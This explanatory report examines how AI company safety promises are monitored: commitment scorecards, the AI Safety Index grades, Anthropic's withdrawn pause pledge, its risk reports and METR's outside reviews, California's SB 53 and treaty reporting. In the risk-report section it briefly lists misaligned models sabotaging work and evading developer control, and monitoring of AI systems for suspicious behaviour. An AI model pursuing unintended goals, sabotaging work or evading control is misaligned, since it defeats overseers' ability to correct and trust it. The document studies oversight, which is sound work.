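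The proposed report would make a company's silence much less ambiguous, because a company that had promised to report and did not would have broken that promise. Anthropic already had a web page listing its commitments beside its actions, which the researchers praised as a model for others. But outsiders still need to check such accounts. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding people who found flaws, but the researchers rejected the claim because the company did not specify that its scheme covered its AI systems. They also rejected Meta's claim that publishing information about its models counted as sharing information on risks, because they required sharing beyond what was already public.

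The researchers also suggested that companies explain which actions they would have taken without the commitments. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for instance, but companies have commercial reasons to advertise those anyway. The scores therefore cannot show how much the White House commitments changed companies' conduct, and there is no evidence so far that the study itself led any company to change. The researchers cite a 2024 study by Kogen, which found that an older scorecard, Ranking Digital Rights' index of technology and telecommunications companies, gave campaigners useful and newsworthy information. That finding supports using scorecards to attract attention.

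### The Seoul tracker and the problem of a single score

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, had already graded the 16 original signatories on the Seoul commitments. It announced the grades on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline for publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus, and six organisations received an F. Ten, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to publicly fulfil at least one component of the commitments.

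In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the 16, though xAI's was a draft. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices.

The Midas Project also judged what the frameworks contained, and found even the better ones vague about which risks would be unacceptable. Meta's promised to protect its models from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which lets Meta decide how much security is worth paying for. Assessors can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as a commitment. A letter grade for a whole company combines many such judgments, whereas a reader who disagrees with one of the 480 scores in the White House study can change it and recalculate the total.

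Neither exercise appears to have been fully repeated. Wang and colleagues describe theirs as a one-off. The Midas Project continued to watch individual companies. In May 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own 10 May deadline for a final framework, according to *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025). But there is no sign that it has regraded all 16 companies.

Other scorecards cannot fill the gap because they use different rubrics. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and gave Anthropic about 34% of the available marks. Within one year, Anthropic had received a B-minus, 80% and this 34%. Each assessor measured something different, so these results don't show that Anthropic improved and then got worse.

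A much simpler measure, the number of companies with published frameworks, allows a comparison over time. METR counted 12 in March 2025, including two companies that had joined the commitments after the summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the same 12 in December, out of 20 signatories. No other signatory had published a framework that METR counted in those nine months, although xAI's was no longer a draft. The count doesn't measure the quality of the frameworks, but later assessors can use it as a baseline.

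Wang and colleagues published the criteria and search scripts from the White House study, so another team could apply the same 30 indicators to the companies' current models. The original scores may be out of date for some companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) covered new results from the AI Safety Index, which grades companies twice a year, and reported that companies were backing away from earlier promises.

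## The AI Safety Index: grades for AI companies twice a year

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes safety grades for leading AI companies about every six months. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0), and Mistral came last with an F (0.33).

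The index should be more useful than a one-off exercise such as the White House study, because readers can look for improvement since the last edition. But the panel, indicators and list of companies have all changed between editions, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Companies do not have to answer its questions or respond to its findings.

### How the reviewers reach a grade

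The institute used a public leaderboard from April 2026 to choose companies with highly capable models, and made sure to include at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Anthropic's grades from the last two editions serve as an example.

| Domain | Indicators in 2026 | What reviewers consider, for example | Anthropic, Winter 2025 | Anthropic, Summer 2026 |
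|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, access for outside testers | B | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risks | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D | D+ |
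| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B- | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Voluntary commitments, incident reports, positions on AI laws | A- | B+ |

Most of the evidence comes from documents the companies published, supplemented by news reports and outside research. The institute also emailed each company 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

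OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. It also disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company, and it was criticised for this in the published findings. No other company disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so none of them attracted the same criticism. Companies raised the same problem about ranking the G7 reports, where a candid answer could hurt a company more than silence.

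The reviewers are mostly professors, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford, who co-wrote one of the rival designs for the UN panel. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and did not score the indicators separately, so each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. One reviewer could treat independent audits as the most important part of risk assessment while another gave all six indicators equal weight. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

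These discretionary weights let experts focus on what they think matters most, whereas under the White House study's fixed rubric, a commitment's weight depended only on how many indicators it had. But discretion also lets reviewers treat the same gap in the evidence differently. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The first group could reasonably give a lower grade than the second even if both agreed on the facts.

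Differences in national law complicate the grading further. Chinese companies must follow binding rules on matters such as labelling AI-generated content, while American companies have made more voluntary promises. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain but let them decide how much credit a company deserves for complying with the law. The published findings attribute Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the company's own leadership on safety.

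The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It does not grade the protection of model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough about it. The benchmarks in the "current harms" domain depend less on companies' claims, because outside researchers run the tests, but one reviewer cautioned that the domain does not fully represent the harm AI systems are causing.

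### The grades of July 2026

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), used evidence up to 8 November 2025 and covered eight companies.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | -0.07 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
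| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | -0.11 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | -0.55 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | |

The top three companies' scores barely changed. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because a 0.03 fall in its score took it across a grade boundary. The institute printed the grade as a C in its table but a C+ in the accompanying text.

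Meta was the only company to improve. Reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework and signs that it had begun to take the most severe risks seriously. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to generate sexual images of children, and criticised the company for having no clear procedure linking its risk thresholds to release decisions.

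Existential safety was the weakest domain, with no grade above a D+. Reviewers found that no company had a credible plan for controlling much more capable systems. They also found that none had run human uplift trials on the flagship models under review. These trials are controlled experiments that test whether access to a model makes people better at dangerous tasks, such as producing a pathogen.

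### Rebuilding Anthropic's score

A reader can try to check Anthropic's 2.66 using the six published letters. On the institute's scale a B+ is worth 3.3, a B 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and a D+ 1.3. Anthropic's summer grades therefore give:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 0.11 higher, probably because of rounding. The institute seems to round down when it converts scores to letters, since it gave Anthropic a C+ for 2.66, which is closer to a B-. It may do the same for each domain. For example, if three reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, a B- and a B, the average would be 2.8, but the published letter would still be a B-. If the institute does round this way, Anthropic's six letters are consistent with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

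All nine published scores are higher than the averages of the companies' letter grades, as would happen if the letters were rounded down. OpenAI's letter grades average 2.10, while its published score is 2.28. Z.ai's average 0.57, while its published score is 0.88.

The reviewers' weights probably do not explain the gap. They affect the letter grade each reviewer gives, but according to the institute, the six domains then count equally. The weights could still have had a large effect on the grades. Readers cannot tell how large, because the institute does not publish the individual grades, the weights or the number of reviewers who graded each domain.

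Readers of the White House study can correct a score they dispute, but someone who thinks the index's reviewers were too lenient about audits cannot tell how much audits counted toward the grade. Confidentiality may help academics grade powerful companies frankly, but the institute could publish the individual grades without the reviewers' names.

### What carries over from one edition to the next

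The institute kept all 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, so readers can compare the underlying facts between editions. These are often easier to interpret than the grades. For instance, five companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025, and no others had by June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai had still not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul.

The grades are harder to compare. Both new indicators, on serious safety incidents and military use, are in the current harms domain. Meta's grade there fell from a D+ to a D-, and reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Meta's conduct may have worsened, or reviewers may have given more weight to conduct the old indicators did not cover. Similarly, several companies began to drop their bans on military work in 2024, but the index had no indicator for military work until 2026.

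The panel also changed. Two of the eight winter reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, left, and Trager joined. If five people grade a company on one domain, and a reviewer who gives it a B replaces one who would have given it a D, the domain score rises by 0.4 and the overall score by about 0.07, even though the company has done nothing. That is as large as Google DeepMind's decline and larger than the changes for Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute could remove this problem by also publishing averages for the six reviewers who served on both panels.

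Adding companies distorts any average for the industry. The mean score fell from 1.56 in the winter to 1.27 in the summer, but for the eight companies in both editions it fell only to 1.39. About two-fifths of the apparent decline comes from adding Mistral. Earlier comparisons have the same problem, since the 2024 edition covered six companies and the edition described in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) covered seven.

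Changes of more than half a point, such as those for xAI and DeepSeek, are too large to have come from one new reviewer. xAI's change could partly reflect missing evidence, since the company answered the winter survey but not the summer one, and its governance grade fell from a D to an F. DeepSeek answered neither survey, so its decline needs another explanation.

### A publisher with a cause

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the grades, also campaigns for AI regulation. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules, according to a list of announcements beside its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. In a statement released with the July grades, its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff." Axios pointed out that the reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI.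 One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which advocates for regulation. One of the indicators concerns how companies respond to proposed safety laws.

Two indicators are especially open to criticism. One gives companies credit for answering the Future of Life Institute's own survey. The other gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 open letter that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The institute argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. But a company could oppose a ban and still test its models carefully, so the endorsement indicator measures agreement with a policy more than safety. Answering the survey is at least a form of disclosure, but the institute could use the answers as evidence without also rewarding companies for replying.

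If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, these two together would make up a thirtieth of the overall score. Going from an F to an A on both would raise that score by about 0.13. This is far too little to explain the top three companies' lead, but it could change the order of companies with close scores. Z.ai finished fifth, 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the letter, while Alibaba Cloud did neither.

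The institute's best defence is that it publishes the evidence it gave reviewers for each company, with links to the sources. A critic could give the same evidence to a different panel and compare the results. The institute's staff do not award the grades, and it says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. The White House study also supports the broad ranking, since it had the same three companies at the top, though in a different order. But both exercises rely heavily on what companies disclose, so they may share a bias towards those that publish the most.

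Mistral objected on other grounds, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights for anyone to download, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. This is a fair criticism of some indicators, such as the one on preventing users from removing safeguards by retraining a model. But it does not explain Mistral's failing grades for governance and safety frameworks, because a company with open models can still publish a whistleblower policy and a safety framework.

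### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

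Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026, between the two editions of the index. In a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The company now separates the measures it will take regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It commits to following the recommendations only where it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

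The argument is partly reasonable, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice. The replacement is also much harder for outsiders to monitor, because they must now ask what Anthropic believes about its competitors as well as whether it has the required safeguards.

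The reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated, with Google DeepMind effectively voiding the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards in light of the risks from other developers' models. If it does, it must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than those of the other developers, and not increase the overall risk of severe harm. One reviewer concluded that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board."

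In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these proposals depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. No company could therefore break such a promise alone. The proposals also do not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

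Despite the reviewers' criticism, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ to a B- after it dropped the pledge. Reviewers praised the new framework's detailed definitions, risk tiers and provisions for outside review. None of the four indicators in this domain specifically measures whether a company kept its earlier promises. The reviewers judged the framework mainly against general standards for managing risk, and it may well have improved on those. A strict monitoring report would have started from the 2023 pledge and recorded that Anthropic had withdrawn it. The index mentions the withdrawal in its written findings, but a reader who looked only at the grades would see progress.

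Anthropic deserves some credit for being open about the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that officially dropping a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. Because Anthropic dates its policy versions, outsiders can also see when it dropped the promise.

### Whether the grades changed conduct

Tegmark, whose organization publishes the index, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and cited growing participation as a sign that they cared. No company appears to have publicly credited the index with a change in its practices. Participation has grown since the early editions, but it fell as a share of the companies graded, from five of eight in the winter to five of nine in the summer.

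The index may have influenced two changes. In 2025 the institute recommended that Meta complete the survey, and in 2026 Meta did, though its new leadership may explain its greater openness. Anthropic shared details of its whistleblower policy for the winter edition and promised to publish a version soon, which it had done by June 2026. The survey's many questions about whistleblowing may have encouraged this, but Anthropic could have had other reasons.

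The Future of Life Institute noted that companies also published fuller safety frameworks during this period, but legal deadlines in the European Union and the United States were approaching, and laws that require such documents are a more obvious cause than a nonprofit's grade. Public rankings have influenced some governments, but mostly where sanctions or aid were at stake. An AI company that gets an F from the institute faces neither sanctions nor a loss of aid.

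The retreat from pause pledges is stronger evidence of the index's limits. Four of the companies it graded most highly weakened their pledges while the institute was grading them. Anthropic said it did so because of competition, which a better grade would do little to relieve. In July 2026 the institute recommended that Anthropic restore its unilateral commitment. A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July, the day after Axios reported the grades, which was too soon for it to be a considered response. In it, the company still said that it could not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

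## Company risk reports: outside review and legal duties

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it also promised to produce regular risk reports, in which it assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe and whether their benefits justify the risk. It published the second report on 14 August 2026. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, compared the public version with a private one and concluded that the public version understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

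No law required Anthropic to allow METR's review, and Anthropic controlled how much of METR's evidence the public could see. Since 2025, California and the European Union have required some kinds of safety reporting, but neither requires this kind of public outside review.

### What Anthropic has promised to report

The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The August report covered models up to 15 July, exactly 30 days before publication, and the next one is due by mid-February 2027. A report must include every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than the models in earlier reports.

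Anthropic has to cover at least four threats:

- models that help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- models that replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, carrying out sabotage where people rely on them heavily
- models that automate research, above all AI research, so fast that the other threats develop very quickly

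For each threat, Anthropic must present its evidence, describe its safeguards and estimate the risk that remains. It must also list any notable departures from the safeguards described in its previous report, and any goals it missed in its published safety roadmap. The G7 questionnaire has no comparable requirement. These lists give readers a baseline, although Anthropic sets the roadmap goals itself and does not regard them as "hard commitments".

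The August report admitted at least one failure that outsiders could hardly have learned about otherwise. For eleven months, Anthropic did not notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's guide to the 186-page document, noted that Anthropic had raised its risk ratings for two of the four threats, in one case because of this gap, though neither rating went above "low".

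The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose. His praise assumed that the company was not leaving out the worst, which readers of a self-report always have to assume. GovAI noted when the policy came out that risk reports still rely largely on the company's own account.

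### When outsiders must check a report

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

The public receives a redacted version. Anthropic lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for removing material, but the list is not exhaustive. The company promises to disclose every redaction and to try to give a brief reason for each.

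Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the report is redacted so heavily that readers cannot meaningfully judge its conclusions. In that case, the reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or reveal confidential information, but is otherwise free to criticise the company. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review on its own initiative, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

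The first condition gives Anthropic an incentive to underestimate how far its models have advanced, because an underestimate lets it avoid the compulsory review most likely to expose the mistake. In August it had not concluded that any model crossed the threshold, so this rule did not require it to involve METR.

In a separate annual review, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that a report came out on time, but would not assess whether its conclusions were right.

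### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The dispute between METR and Anthropic was about the fourth threat, automated research. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and that continuing the trend seems likely to speed up progress even more.

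Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

The gain would therefore be 81-fold, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling the input to research does not always double the progress.

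In the public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

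The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it would also have been true of 1.3, and a reader could easily have imagined a comfortable margin. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because a factor of two is central to the threshold at which Anthropic's policy calls for stronger precautions. Researchers who scored only the public documents, as in the White House study, would have had no reason to give this statement a lower score.

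In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

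METR had found a similar weakness in Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion. METR then updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it described. This is fairly good evidence that outside review can improve what a company publishes, though a better-argued report does not make a model safer.

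The terms of review also improved during the year. Three METR researchers separately examined the August report's section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that they worked only from the internal report and that Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it did not use this right and made no redactions. For the November review, METR had extensive internal data and the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Such a right is valuable because readers might never learn about a review that a company had vetoed.

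The November review appeared almost four months after the report's coverage date, and four days later Anthropic issued a system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. A careful review of a six-monthly report can easily arrive too late to influence decisions about the models it covers.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as its November review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

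METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. One of the main public measures METR used was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. The result depended considerably on how METR analysed the data.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
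|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's scores on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR said the figure of 1.4 might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other developers' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very uncertain about this.

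A sceptic could reasonably argue from the public figures alone that the acceleration was much smaller than twofold. METR also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models and, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Readers therefore cannot check some of the evidence most relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

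Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because details of which research methods produced the largest gains could help competitors, including any with weaker safeguards, build more dangerous models sooner. But the same details are commercially valuable, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so outsiders cannot tell which redactions it would have made for safety alone.

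Readers must instead decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. It had also criticised both risk reports. But unlike an inspector under an arms control treaty, METR can return only with Anthropic's permission, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Anthropic gave METR much wider access after the critical review of the February report, which is some evidence that METR did not lose access because of its criticism.

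Another option is to show the evidence in confidence to a body with public authority. Mowshowitz, who was glad that Anthropic had allowed the study even with redactions, endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. Legislators could then question Anthropic about the missing evidence without revealing it to competitors, as long as they kept it secret.

### Anthropic reports that it has met its threshold

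Anthropic's next important statement on the subject appeared in a document for investors. Zinner traced the wording through three versions of the prospectus that the company filed with the US securities regulator:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research.
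- On 10 November, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The last version came five days after METR published its findings, so METR's work may have prompted it. That work could have influenced Anthropic well before 5 November, because METR staff had been inside the company since August and Anthropic had the right to redact their work before publication. However, Anthropic did not attribute the decision to METR, and it had another strong reason to be frank, because companies that mislead investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits. The timing alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

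The basis for the decision is also hard to check because Anthropic relied on forecasts it has not published. It did not identify the future models it had in mind, or state how much acceleration it expected and when. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reached a similar conclusion based on acceleration that had already happened, which outsiders can at least partly test. Mowshowitz reported that Cotra read METR's findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold already appeared to have been crossed.

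Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed only the company's safety publications could easily have missed the filing.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop developing models. Its policy sets out other measures, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. In the November filing, Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

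In the policy's overview of measures for this threshold, Anthropic promises risk reports "subject to external review". But the detailed rules require a review only when a report covers a model that has already crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's decision concerned models it expects to build. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic could therefore argue that its next risk report does not need an outside review, even though it has announced that the threshold is met. It could settle the matter by committing to a review now.

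### What California makes compulsory

Anthropic revised its policy four times between the February rewrite and July 2026, and it can change the rules on risk reports again with its board's approval. A company cannot change a statute on its own. The governor of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

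The law applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, have additional duties. Much of the reporting goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the response to disasters.

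| What the developer must report | Who must do it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed at least once a year, with material changes published and explained within 30 days | The public |
| A transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with summaries of risk assessments from large ones | By the time of release | The public |
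| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services or, in an emergency, another suitable authority |

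California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it leaves much of a framework's content to the company. A developer with a vague framework therefore has less to comply with than one that makes precise promises, so the law may discourage precise promises.

The state attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or file a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited false statement. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The prospect of a public lawsuit probably matters more to them than the fine.

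California must also publish its own reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must produce an annual report on whistleblower disclosures. Both reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so they may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but they will not let readers compare a particular company's conduct with its promises.

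Outsiders also cannot easily find out whether companies are filing the summaries on internal use. These summaries, the incident reports and the whistleblowers' disclosures are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual report on incidents does not have to include a count of the summaries. A list of the companies that filed on time would let the public check compliance with at least that part of the law without revealing trade secrets.

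### Would the law have changed the August report?

California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic could probably have defended the statement "not yet by a factor of 2" on these grounds, since its central estimate was below two.

The law might not have covered the statement. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Faster research could make such incidents more likely, but it is not itself a catastrophic risk under this definition.

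Anthropic's promise to publish risk reports may also not be legally binding. The promise is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic treats as a voluntary framework, and the company writes that it handles California's requirements in separate documents. If those documents do not repeat the promise, Anthropic could violate its policy by publishing a risk report late without necessarily breaking the law.

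The law's rules on redaction would help an investigator more. A company can remove material from a required publication to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general could try to obtain that version and compare it with the public one, much as METR did with Anthropic's report, but the law does not require anyone to routinely compare them. A large developer must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it can comply by disclosing that none did.

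The European Union relies more on its regulator. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send a detailed model report to the European Commission's AI Office before putting one of the most capable models on the EU market. They must publish only a summary, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office can question a company about evidence that no competitor will see, and the Commission can impose much larger fines under the AI Act than California can. But the public cannot check whether the office noticed a misleading figure or asked the company to correct it.

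## Human rights treaties: states report and experts question them

The Convention against Torture, a UN treaty in force since 1987, requires governments to report regularly on what they do to prevent and punish torture. A committee of ten independent experts compares each report with evidence from other sources, questions the government in public and publishes its conclusions. In Bovens's terms, the committee is a forum that can question and judge governments but cannot punish them. The UN's other main human rights treaties have similar committees.

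Two political scientists have found that countries' human rights scores tend to improve with repeated reviews under the convention, although the reviews may not be the cause. The convention's main weakness is that many governments do not report. As of 1 May 2026, more than a third of its 176 parties had an overdue report.

### One cycle of review

According to OMCT, the World Organisation Against Torture, a government must submit its first report within a year of the treaty taking effect in its country, and the committee asks for another every four years. The government describes its own laws, court cases, prisons and police training, just as a company reports on itself when it answers the G7 questionnaire.

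Campaign groups and national human rights institutions send the committee their own accounts, known as shadow reports. OMCT coordinates the groups' contributions. According to OMCT, representatives of 40 organisations briefed the experts in private before the November 2025 reviews, and representatives of 25 did so before the reviews the following spring (OMCT 2026). Some informants risk retaliation at home, so one committee member deals with reprisals. Travel to Geneva is another obstacle, because the UN stopped letting outside groups join by video in January 2024. The committee complains that this limits who can take part.

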